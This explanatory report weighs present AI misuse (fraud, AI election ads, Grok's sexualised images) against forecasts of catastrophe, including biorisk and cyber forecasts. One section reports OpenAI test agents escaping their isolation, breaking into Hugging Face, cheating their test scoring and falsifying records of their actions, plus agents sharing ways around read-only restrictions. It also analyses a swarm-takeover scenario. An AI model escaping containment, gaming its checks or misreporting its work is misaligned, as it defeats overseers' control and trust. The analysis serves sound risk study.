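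None of these figures measures an effect on voters. PolitiFact found that one group's AI ads about the Texas Senate race had appeared on Facebook screens about 1.4 million times by late June, which could mean 1.4 million people or far fewer who saw them repeatedly. The ads could even backfire, and FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* refers to growing evidence that such ads do. About 90% of the AI ads came from groups affiliated with the Republicans, so their influence will be hard to separate from everything else that affected the Republican vote.

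### Sexual images made with Grok

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into the social network X. In late December 2025, users began asking it to undress people in photographs. SpaceDaily reports that this took no skill, because a request such as "put her in a bikini" was enough. Making these pictures requires an image generator as well as a language model, so an assessment limited to text would miss this harm.

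The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the nonprofit took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok produced in that time. Of those sampled, 12,995, or 65%, were sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

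With a sample this large, chance would shift the 3 million by only about 1% either way. The estimate for children rests on roughly 100 images, so chance could put the true number between about 18,000 and 28,000. Errors in sorting the images, which the centre did partly with AI, may matter more than chance. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) analysed X's data for the *New York Times* and estimated that there were at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The centre's figure for women was almost 2 million, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*.

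These are counts of images rather than victims, and one woman may appear in hundreds of them. Some people may have asked for pictures of themselves, and the centre did not check for consent, as Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes. Official complaints are a poor substitute for a count of victims. In all of 2025 the FBI received only 214 AI-related complaints about crimes against children, probably because many victims never learn that an image exists or are ashamed to report it.

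AI's contribution is much clearer here than in fraud, because Grok made every image in the count. It is uncertain how many of its users would otherwise have used another tool. Photo editors and "undressing" apps already existed, but they took more effort and did not post the result publicly under the victim's photograph. Even if nine in ten of the images would have appeared anyway, Grok would have added 300,000 in 11 days. A better estimate would come from counting similar images across several services before and after 14 January 2026, when X restricted the feature.

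### How the three harms compare

| Harm | Best available count | Severity for a victim | How well AI's share is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 22,364 AI-related complaints to the FBI in 2025 | About $40,000 on average, sometimes life savings | Poorly, because the label only records a mention of AI |
| Propaganda | $187 million spent on AI ads in the 2026 midterms | Usually slight for one voter, but possibly large for a close election | Partly for the content, hardly at all for votes |
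| Sexual images | About 3 million images by Grok in 11 days | Humiliation or blackmail, and abuse where the victim is a child | Well for who made the image, less well for what users would have done without Grok |

Of the three, fraud almost certainly has the most victims and costs the most money, but it is unclear how much of the increase is due to AI. The case that AI has already added serious harm is strongest for sexual images, even though they use the technology in the least sophisticated way. There is good evidence that AI makes propaganda cheaper to produce and that chatbots can persuade people who talk to them, but very little evidence that either has changed the result of an election.

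## Scoring warnings and reassurances against what happened

Deloitte projected that AI could push American fraud losses to $40 billion in 2027. The projection is hard to score, even though it gives an amount and a year, because "could" covers any chance from 1% to 99%. Losses of only $25 billion wouldn't prove Deloitte wrong, and if losses passed $40 billion, we still wouldn't know how confident it had been. Many warnings and reassurances about AI have this fault, so both sides can claim afterwards that they were right.

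### What a forecast needs

Anyone can score a forecast that names an event, a date and a probability. The event has to be clear enough that people who disagree about AI would still agree on whether it happened. "AI will transform cybercrime by 2028" is too vague. A better forecast would be "There is a 70% chance that, by the end of 2028, ransomware that queries a language model as it runs will lock a British hospital out of its records."

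A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose people warn of ten attacks and three take place. A forecaster who gave each attack a 30% chance averages (3 × 0.7² + 7 × 0.3²) / 10 = 0.21. One who dismissed all ten at 0% averages 0.30, and one who gave all ten a 90% chance averages 0.57. A single forecast is much harder to judge, because events with a 30% chance should happen three times in ten.

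British intelligence analysts describe probabilities using a fixed scale of words, the probability yardstick. According to the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, NCSC analysts use it for every judgement and prediction.

| Term | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 5% or less |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
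| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95% or more |

The everyday meaning of these words can make risks seem smaller than intended. "Realistic possibility" means nearly even odds, and events rated "unlikely" should still happen about three times in ten.

### What forecasters expected of the Active Site trial

Before the results of the Active Site trial were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many novices would complete all three core laboratory tasks. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the three groups' forecasts.

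| Median forecast | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 people | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. A forecast of 27% means about 21 successes among the 77 people in the model group, but only four succeeded. That result suggests a true rate between about 1% and 13%, so chance can't easily explain the gap. The overall forecast for the internet group, 12%, was much better, and chance could explain how far it was from the result.

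The virologists did worst, mainly because they overestimated how many beginners could do the work with only the internet, putting the share at nearly a third. They expected models to raise the success rate by only a third, while the superforecasters expected it to double. The ranking of the groups is uncertain because none of the differences between them was statistically significant, though the same order appeared in more than three-quarters of the simulated samples that the researchers drew from their data.

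The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%, but a quarter of them said 0.005% or less and another quarter said 1% or more, a 200-fold gap. After 65 of them learned the trial's results and answered again, the median fell to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues count 26 who lowered their estimates, 30 who made no change and nine who raised theirs, but they write in their summary that most forecasters lowered their estimates slightly.

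The two estimates only partly measure opinion about misuse, because the question also covered accidents such as a laboratory leak. The outcome in 2028 won't show who was right either, because a year without an outbreak has a 99.7% chance under the first estimate and 99.8% under the second.

Their forecasts about future trials are easier to test. The median forecaster expected 7% of the model group to succeed if the trial were repeated with newer models in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. Half of the forecasts for 2026 lay between 6% and 7.5%, or about five or six people in a group of 77. The forecasters may have overcorrected, since SecureBio and RAND's reanalysis of the trial found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held novices back. If a new trial found that 25% succeeded with models and 5% without, the forecasters' median estimate of the outbreak risk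 would rise to 0.7%.

### A virology test that models passed years early

Experts had already made the opposite error. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the risk from more capable models. The median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. This estimate rose to 1.5% if models gained several new abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

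The median respondent thought models would not reach that level until after 2030, but when the researchers gave the test to virologists for comparison, they found that models had already reached it. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* identifies the model as OpenAI's o3. Most of the experts had expected the abilities in the study to arrive between 2030 and 2040, so their forecasts for this one were at least five years too late.

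The 1.5% estimate assumed several abilities, only one of which was a score on a written test, so it doesn't follow that the risk has risen to 1.5%. Later in 2025, the people who forecast the Active Site trial gave a median of 0.3% for 2028, although models had already passed the virology test.

The two studies had different participants, but together they give little support to the idea that experts simply exaggerate AI's abilities. Forecasters underestimated how well models could do on a test and overestimated how much models would help a beginner in the lab. Someone who expected test scores and practical help to improve together could easily have made both mistakes.

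### Early warnings

In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld the full version because of concerns about "malicious applications of the technology", such as fake news and automated spam. It released larger versions in stages, then published the full model in November 2019 and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

GPT-2 has since become a standard example of a false alarm. OpenAI gave no probability or date, so its warning can't be scored exactly. After the full model was public, OpenAI's caution could no longer explain the lack of visible harm, so that lack is good evidence that GPT-2 itself was not very dangerous. The concern about the technology has held up better, since criminals now write scam messages with language models, though ones far more capable than GPT-2.

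Amodei's testimony to a Senate subcommittee in July 2023 is closer to a forecast. He extrapolated to the systems he expected in two to three years and saw "a substantial risk" that AI would be able to "fill in all the missing pieces" for a large-scale biological attack. That period ran from July 2025 to July 2026.

At the start of the period, the Active Site trial found no clear benefit for novices. Near the end, Anthropic judged that its strongest model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. Amodei's warning was therefore too early for beginners and, if one trusts his own company's judgement, partly right for capable groups. Nobody is known to have used a model to carry out a large biological attack, but that doesn't refute him, because he was forecasting what models would be able to do and developers have added safeguards to prevent such use.

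Conditional warnings are hard to score when the condition isn't met. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, PauseAI's *Anthropic has just built an AI that could take down the internet* called it the first model that would pose "a credible risk of civilisational catastrophe" if released openly. Anthropic kept it closed, but the November release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights comes close to meeting PauseAI's condition, because that model matched the later Mythos 5 on some hacking tests. No catastrophe followed in the first month. That counts only slightly against the warning, because attackers may need longer to adopt a new model and a credible risk can exist without a disaster.

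### The forecasts of Britain's cyber agency

The NCSC has published dated forecasts since January 2024, which makes its record unusually useful. *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* said that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. That forecast may well be true, but a count of attacks can't confirm it, because attacks might have increased without AI. The report does not account for this when it adds that more numerous, complex and damaging operations would show that attackers had harnessed AI effectively.

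They also judged it "unlikely" that attackers would achieve more advanced uses of AI before 2025. That forecast held up, since the advanced cases that later drew attention, such as the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, date from 2025 or after.

The same assessment included a table forecasting how much AI would help three levels of attacker by about January 2026. The NCSC expected novices to gain most in phishing and nothing in lateral movement, or spreading through a network. This fits the later evidence fairly well, since only 6.5% of the users in Anthropic's study of banned accounts sought help with lateral movement. But the NCSC expected only "minimal uplift" there for the most capable states, which now looks too low because GTG-1002 had Claude do much of the work inside its victims' networks in September 2025. The NCSC had assumed no breakthrough in transformative AI and advised readers to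 keep that assumption under review.

In May 2025 the NCSC forecast that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were "unlikely to 2027" and that skilled people would need to stay involved. If the midpoint of "unlikely" is 30%, the Brier score will be 0.09 if no such attack happens and 0.49 if one does. Every criminal or state operation that Google described in November 2026 involved a person. But no human directed the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, so the event may already have happened, depending on whether an attack needs a human attacker. The NCSC didn't specify this, or whether "to 2027" means the start or the end of that year.

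Other forecasts in the 2025 assessment have done well. It said skilled attackers were "highly likely" to be using AI automation to evade detection and work at greater scale by 2027, and that AI would "almost certainly" shorten the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation. Google's cases from late 2026 show attackers doing both. These forecasts were safer because attackers were already moving in that direction.

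The latest forecast dates from 3 November 2026. In *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*, Poireault (2026) reports that the NCSC considers it "highly likely" that financially motivated hackers will use AI-powered malware against British power stations, airports and hospitals by 2028. The forecast has a deadline, a probability of 80 to 90% and a fairly clear target. However, it could come true without AI having added any harm, because "AI-powered" malware is not necessarily more effective. The Russian malware LAMEHUG, for example, contained instructions for a language model without becoming noticeably more effective.

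Headlines tend to leave out the probability. The headline of the NCSC's own announcement, *Cyber chief* (2026), presents it as settled that the UK is "facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years". In mid-2026, the intelligence agencies of five English-speaking countries issued a warning about AI hacking that was also more measured than "some of the breathless headlines about it", according to Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026).

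### Reassurances with a short life

Most reassurances about hacking described the present, and later readers took them as forecasts. In February 2024 OpenAI stated, reasonably, that GPT-4 offered "only limited, incremental capabilities for malicious cybersecurity tasks" beyond what people could do with existing tools. But by June 2025, according to Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025), the AI company XBOW had submitted more than 1,000 new software flaws in a few months and topped the American leaderboard of HackerOne, a platform that rewards people for reporting them. Anyone who still cited OpenAI's statement then as evidence that models could not hack was applying a claim about GPT-4 to later models.

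In April 2026 the head of the NCSC, Richard Horne, told Sky News that he did not consider AI a national security threat at present, because new models were "not finding new attacks, they're just exposing more security vulnerabilities". Fosse 107's *UK's top cybersecurity chief warns against AI threats* reports that he nonetheless called such models "warning shots" and wanted organisations to act with ten times the urgency. In November Horne again said that AI had not invented new ways to attack, but this time he warned of "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents. He drew a different conclusion from much the same description of the technique, which suggests that the familiarity of an attack was never a good reason for calm.

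Another kind of reassurance cites disasters that have not happened. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) notes that "humans are still around" three years after the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful models. But the letter did not predict extinction by 2026, so survival until then is very weak evidence against it. The article's stronger point is that American unemployment was still only 4.3%, which is a fair reply to anyone who had forecast mass unemployment by then.

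### The swarm that attacked Hugging Face

An incident in July prompted the most disputed forecast of 2026. OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in exploiting software flaws, and had reduced their safeguards to see their full ability. In *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'*, Franzen (2026) reports that the models found a previously unknown flaw in the infrastructure meant to isolate them, reached the wider internet and eventually broke into Hugging Face, with an internal research model doing most of this.

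The roughly 1,200 agents that found one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on their message board, where they divided the work and shared what they learned. They were trying to cheat the system that scored their tests. Some ran experiments that put their scores at risk because the results might help the group, and some falsified records of their actions. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that OpenAI did not know the attack was under way.

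*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) provides some outside confirmation. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. OpenAI limited their review to 7–13 July, so readers depend on the company's own account for the rest.

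Franzen also describes an earlier lapse, in which OpenAI agents with supposedly read-only internet access left about 18,000 posts on a neglected German programmers' wiki, trading answers and ways around their restrictions. Researchers have also linked OpenAI agents to malicious packages uploaded in May to RubyGems, a widely used library of software components.

### "Taking over the entire internet"

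In September, Amodei argued that a more capable swarm that was similarly misaligned (pursuing goals its developer did not intend) could have caused catastrophic damage. He worried that such a swarm might be only 6 to 12 months away from seizing "the entire internet with a persistent botnet" (a network of hijacked devices under common control).

Amodei used the warning to support a three-step plan to slow the growth of AI capabilities. AI companies would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and finally governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, saw the essay as marketing for a company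 that has always used danger to promote itself. Amodei does have a commercial interest in how people see AI risk, but that doesn't show whether a botnet of that kind is feasible.

*The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) reports a more useful criticism from Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC. Martin said Amodei's was "not a credible warning" because Amodei did not explain how the attack would work, how the botnet would persist or how it would escape law enforcement. These omissions leave gaps in the argument but do not prove it wrong.

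Numa Dhamani of the security firm iVerify said in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) that a takeover would be nearly impossible and very expensive, because the internet consists of many separate networks and technologies. She thought it more useful to ask what "take over" meant in practice. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute called an AI swarm's need for a model and computing power "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". An ordinary botnet costs little to run once it has hijacked its devices, but an AI swarm needs a model and machines to run it on. The owner of a commercial model can cut off access, and an attacker with an open-weight model has to pay for computing.

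Matt Tait, who used to work for the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, said there was "zero chance" that Anthropic's best models could extract themselves and run in the wild, because they need machines that exist almost only in data centres. Commentators often contrast this with Amodei's warning, but Tait was answering Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee who had said that a model would copy itself to thousands of other computers. Tait's argument doesn't rule out a swarm, which could control hijacked devices while its models stayed in a data centre. "Zero" is also too confident, because a copy might still run in somebody else's data centre.

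Two other experts, both at companies that sell security products, found serious damage plausible. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel told Sabin that swarms could cause "many billions in damage today" by compromising a few widely used software providers. Jack Nelson of Ivanti said that thousands of agents making "good enough" decisions at machine speed could cause meaningful disruption. Neither quoted remark supports the claim that swarms could take over the whole internet.

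### The steps the warning needs

Amodei's forecast depends on a chain of events, and by December 2026 the evidence was much better for the early steps than for the later ones.

1. **Many agents pursue a goal that their developer did not set.** This happened in July and on the German wiki.
2. **They escape the systems meant to contain them.** This also happened in July. OpenAI can repair the flaw they used, but Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents.
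3. **They break into a large share of the world's devices.** The evidence is partial. GPT-6.2 Astra took over a simulated company network without live defenders, and researchers at the firm Calif used AI to help build a worm that could spread between WeChat accounts without anyone clicking on anything. But people directed the work on the worm, which attacked a single product. The step from there to many unrelated systems is the one Dhamani doubts.
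4. **They keep enough computing power.** The July swarm used its developer's resources, and OpenAI failed to notice the attack, so Lee's leash works only if someone is watching. Once OpenAI knew, it could stop the agents. A swarm that hoped to last would need computing power that its owner could not find or would not switch off.
5. **They hold on to the hijacked devices when defenders respond.** Some ordinary botnets have lasted for years, so persistence is possible, but police and technology companies have also shut many down. GPT-6 Astra's score of 52% on Irregular's evasion tests gives little reason to think that AI agents are especially good at hiding.
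6. **The damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars.** The NotPetya attack of 2017 spread through an update to Ukrainian accounting software and cost about $10 billion worldwide. It supports Madduluri's claim about billions and shows that an attacker needn't control the internet to do such damage. Even $200 billion would be 20 times as much.
7. **All this becomes possible by September 2027.** Models improved very quickly on hacking tests between April and December 2026, but no test result converts into a date for a global botnet.

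A small disagreement about each step can add up to a large one about the whole. If steps 3 to 6 each have a 50% chance, given that the earlier steps succeed, the chance of all four is about 6%. At 80% each, it is 41%. Each estimate should assume the earlier steps succeeded, because a swarm skilled enough to break into millions of devices would probably also be better than today's agents at keeping control of them.

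The forecast would be testable if it were stated as a probability that, by 12 September 2027, AI agents acting without human instructions will have controlled at least 100 million devices for a month. Neither Amodei nor Ciaran Martin has given such a probability. If this has not happened by then, Amodei could still say that a swarm had been capable of it, or that his plan had helped to prevent it. In the meantime, smaller events would be more informative, such as a swarm running for weeks on stolen computing power, or one regaining access to a network after defenders have removed it.

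## Weighing present misuse against possible catastrophe from AGI

Anyone dividing a budget between fighting fraud and controlling future AI has to compare a harm that is happening now with one that may never happen, while Amodei and his critics still disagree about how likely a global botnet is. The usual method is to calculate the expected loss, which is the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do.

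### Expected loss

The people who forecast the Active Site trial first put the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%, and later at 0.2%. If such an outbreak cost at least $1 trillion, the expected loss would be at least $3 billion by the first estimate and $2 billion by the second. Both are larger than the $893 million in AI-related losses that victims reported to the FBI for 2025. But the forecast also covers outbreaks in which AI plays no part, so a fair comparison would count only the risk that AI adds. The individual forecasts also varied widely, with a quarter implying an expected loss of $50 million or less and another quarter implying $10 billion or more.

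The range is wider still for AGI. If a catastrophe would kill a billion people, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year if its annual chance is one in a million, and a million deaths a year if the chance is one in a thousand. To compare this with fraud, an analyst could value each death at $10 million, roughly the figure American regulators use. The expected loss would then be $10 billion a year at the lower probability and $10 trillion at the higher one.

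The invented scenarios for how much AI added to online fraud in 2025 ranged from about $0.8 billion to almost $3 billion. Perfect fraud data would resolve that difference of about $2 billion, but estimates of the expected loss from catastrophe differ by nearly $10 trillion. Even if AI had caused all $17.7 billion of reported online fraud, and the true worldwide figure were ten times as high, a catastrophe with an annual chance above about 1 in 56,000 would have a larger expected loss.

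The result therefore depends almost entirely on a probability that nobody can measure. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that a sound probability estimate needs either a record of similar events, as car insurers have, or a precise model, as poker players have. Analysts of AI catastrophe have neither, so their estimates are personal judgements that can differ by orders of magnitude. It is also unclear how much good or harm a given policy would do.

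The philosopher Huw Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, replies that risk managers often have to use rough probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986. NASA's managers told the inquiry that they aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the risk at about 1 in 100. These figures also differed by a factor of a thousand, and the engineers were nearly right, since NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights. But some of the engineers who warned about Challenger had designed the part that failed, and Price accepts that experts have a much looser connection to AGI, which nobody has built.

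Narayanan and Kapoor also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show this. They compare it to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then ruled out a collision. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects to treating such risks as a separate, low-priority category. The asteroid example supports that objection, because astronomers responded to the 2% chance by taking more measurements. If research can show whether a danger is real, that is a reason to fund the research, and Narayanan and Kapoor also favour doing so.

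### Precaution

Someone who distrusts the probabilities can argue from precaution instead. Price argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, and criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones. By the same reasoning, Price puts a heavier burden of proof on people who would set aside the risk of extinction than on people who would investigate it.

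The classic objection, known as Pascal's mugging, is that if a tiny probability of an enormous disaster is enough to justify action, anyone can justify any demand by imagining a big enough disaster. Price answers that the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny. One survey of machine learning researchers, cited in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), found a median estimate of a 5% chance that human-level AI could lead to an outcome such as human extinction. This answer relies on the same subjective probabilities that made expected loss unreliable. Price also advises listening to experts, but he acknowledges that major figures are on both sides.

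Price's principle is also more useful for deciding whether a danger deserves attention than for deciding what to do about it, because precautions can cause harm too. Kapoor and Narayanan develop this point in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026. They want stronger justification for a measure if it restricts people because of harms that haven't happened, if it burdens toolmakers rather than the criminals who misuse the tools, or if it bypasses normal lawmaking.

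Amodei makes a similar distinction in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He writes that a credible risk is enough for Anthropic to accept significant costs itself, including filters for biological weapons that account for close to 5% of the cost of running some models. He is more cautious about laws, because they impose costs on people who don't believe in the danger and may be right. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) points out that waiting for definitive evidence may carry risks of its own.

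### How much risk the next $10 million removes

A funder needs to know how much good additional spending would do, and the biggest risk isn't always the best place to spend. As an invented example, suppose AI adds $3 billion a year to fraud losses and a $10 million programme would remove 1% of that, while $10 million of research into controlling advanced AI would remove 0.1% of the risk of the billion-death catastrophe.

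| Annual chance of the catastrophe | Expected loss | Loss the research prevents | Loss the fraud programme prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | $10 billion | $10 million | $30 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 billion | $100 million | $30 million |
| 1 in a thousand | $10 trillion | $10 billion | $30 million |

In the top row, the catastrophe has more than three times the expected loss of the fraud, but the fraud programme does three times as much good as the research. In the bottom row, the research does over 300 times as much good as the fraud programme, as long as it removes 0.1% of the risk. If it removes less than about three millionths of the risk, the fraud programme does more good.

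The main weakness of this method is that nobody can measure such a small fraction. A bank can try a new fraud check on some of its customers and compare their losses with everyone else's. A researcher who studies how to control future AI may never learn whether the work prevented anything, and it could even make things worse by helping developers build more capable systems. An organisation that demands measurable results will therefore tend to choose work on present misuse, even if the other work would have done more good.

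### The case for treating AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor would put most effort into making society harder to damage. They call AI a normal technology, like electricity and the internet. It may transform society, but they expect this to take decades, because organisations have to build products, change how people work and learn what the technology can safely do. For example, a study found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but this use amounted to only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

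Narayanan and Kapoor expect criminals to misuse AI, but they think the main defences belong outside the model. A phishing campaign consists mostly of steps that are harmless in themselves, like reading public profiles and writing a persuasive email. A model asked to write the email can't tell a fraudster from a marketing department, so its developer has to choose between turning away honest users and helping some criminals. The GTG-1002 spies exploited the same weakness when they gave Claude small tasks that each looked legitimate. An email filter or a browser warning can stop a phishing attack whoever wrote the message. Even so, model safeguards seem to have frustrated many users of criminal forums, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that these safeguards slow down casual attackers.

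They call the overall strategy resilience, meaning a society's capacity to limit harm and recover from it. It includes early warning systems, better-protected infrastructure, more technical expertise in government and wider use of AI by defenders. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which tries to keep powerful AI in few hands through licences, export controls or bans on open-weight models. They argue that nonproliferation fails all at once if someone leaks a model's weights or finds a cheaper way to train one. It also leaves many companies dependent on a few models, so one flaw can expose them all, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

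In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan reply to Derek Thompson, a journalist who accepted their economic argument but thought AI's dangers justified extraordinary government action. They stress that slow adoption doesn't protect anyone from misuse, since an attacker needn't reorganise a company before using a new tool. The risk depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more. In 2025 they wrote that automated flaw-finding tends to favour defenders. In 2026 they still thought this was true of the older tools, but warned that AI might shift the balance towards attackers and put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk.

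They also accepted that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run, but rejected it as the main defence because open-weight models were only months behind. AISI's later estimate supports that claim for hacking. But they admitted that governments had so far done little to build resilience.

Their case on loss of control looks weaker after the summer of 2026. They had argued that AI's risks arise mainly from deployment rather than development, and that a system with poor judgement would fail in minor roles before anyone trusted it with important ones. But OpenAI was still testing the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and the agents took access that nobody had given them. The attack did minimal economic damage, which fits the view that ordinary security can limit such failures, but extending trust gradually doesn't protect against a system that takes access without permission.

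### Amodei's case, and his critics

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei asks readers to imagine 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel laureate, appearing in about 2027. He uses this "country of geniuses in a datacenter" to describe what AI might soon be able to do. The AI might turn against people, terrorists might use it, and governments or companies might use it to seize power. It might also cause mass unemployment, or change the world in ways nobody foresaw. In January 2026 he thought such AI could be one to two years away, though possibly much further off.

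Amodei's argument about terrorism assumes that ability and motive rarely occur in the same person. Someone who could release a plague today probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a lot to lose, while a violent loner usually lacks the skill. A model that guided the loner through each step would remove that protection. Amodei wrote that Anthropic's measurements from mid-2025 showed models "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. The Active Site trial, which used models from the same period, suggests a smaller gain for novices doing lab work, though it can't rule out a doubling. Anthropic may have measured different people or tasks.

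Amodei thinks the best objection is that people who want to kill at random may never choose a biology project that takes months. He considers this flimsy protection. He thinks an attack is unlikely to happen as soon as one becomes possible, but he expects the danger to add up across millions of people and several years.

Amodei disagrees most with Narayanan and Kapoor about whether defences outside the model can cope with biological attacks. Narayanan and Kapoor say that measures against existing bioterrorism, such as controls on dangerous materials, will also work against an attacker who uses AI. Amodei supports compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, but he cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu virus. Until screening improves, safeguards on models have to make up for some of its gaps. He also expects biological defence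 to lag behind attack, because a disease spreads by itself, while people have to organise detection, vaccines and treatment for large populations. They are closer on hacking, since Amodei thinks that, with enough investment, defenders could keep up.

Amodei rejects the claim that disaster from loss of control is inevitable. He says it depends on a hidden assumption that AI will single-mindedly pursue one goal, whereas the models Anthropic studies have a jumble of humanlike motives. But he finds it plausible that some of the strange behaviours that training produces will be persistent and destructive. Some critics think he concedes too little. One argues in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, that single-minded pursuit of a goal is a carefully argued conclusion rather than a hidden assumption.

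Other critics say Amodei's conduct doesn't match his warning. Gizmodo's *Anthropic CEO Worries Humanity May Not Be Mature Enough for Advanced AI* criticizes him for continuing to build the technology he fears. It's fair to question his motives, but a company can build something dangerous because it expects less careful rivals to do so anyway, and the danger doesn't depend on his sincerity.

Shakeel Hashim makes a better criticism in Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up*, because he uses Amodei's own dates. Amodei wanted laws that make companies disclose their safety practices, followed by stricter rules if the disclosures revealed a serious danger. But California passed its disclosure law almost three years after ChatGPT came out. If powerful AI is one to two years away, Hashim argues, there isn't time to pass disclosure laws first and stricter rules later.

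Amodei has since moved some way towards Hashim's position. In a January essay, he called even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable" and saw a path only to a "slight moderation". In September, after the attack on Hugging Face, he proposed his three-step plan to slow the growth of AI capabilities, so the January essay no longer fully reflects his views on policy.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

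In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Price objected that they had dismissed the fears of leading scientists without assembling any comparable expertise. Price's objection doesn't refute the claim that talk of doomsday distracts from present risks, because people can pay too much attention to a real danger.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks one version of the distraction argument into two steps: talk of extinction increases excitement about AI and investment in it, and this draws attention away from present harms. Both steps could be wrong. ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for the investment, and may also have caused the fear of extinction. Even if talk of extinction did attract money, that wouldn't mean people cared less about fraud or deepfakes.

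Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether reading about extinction changes what people worry about. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms, or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style the same across groups.

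Participants rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, how likely these were, and how much they would matter. The extinction headlines raised the rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The same rating for immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, although the rise in the third was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Whatever they had read, participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than a catastrophe.

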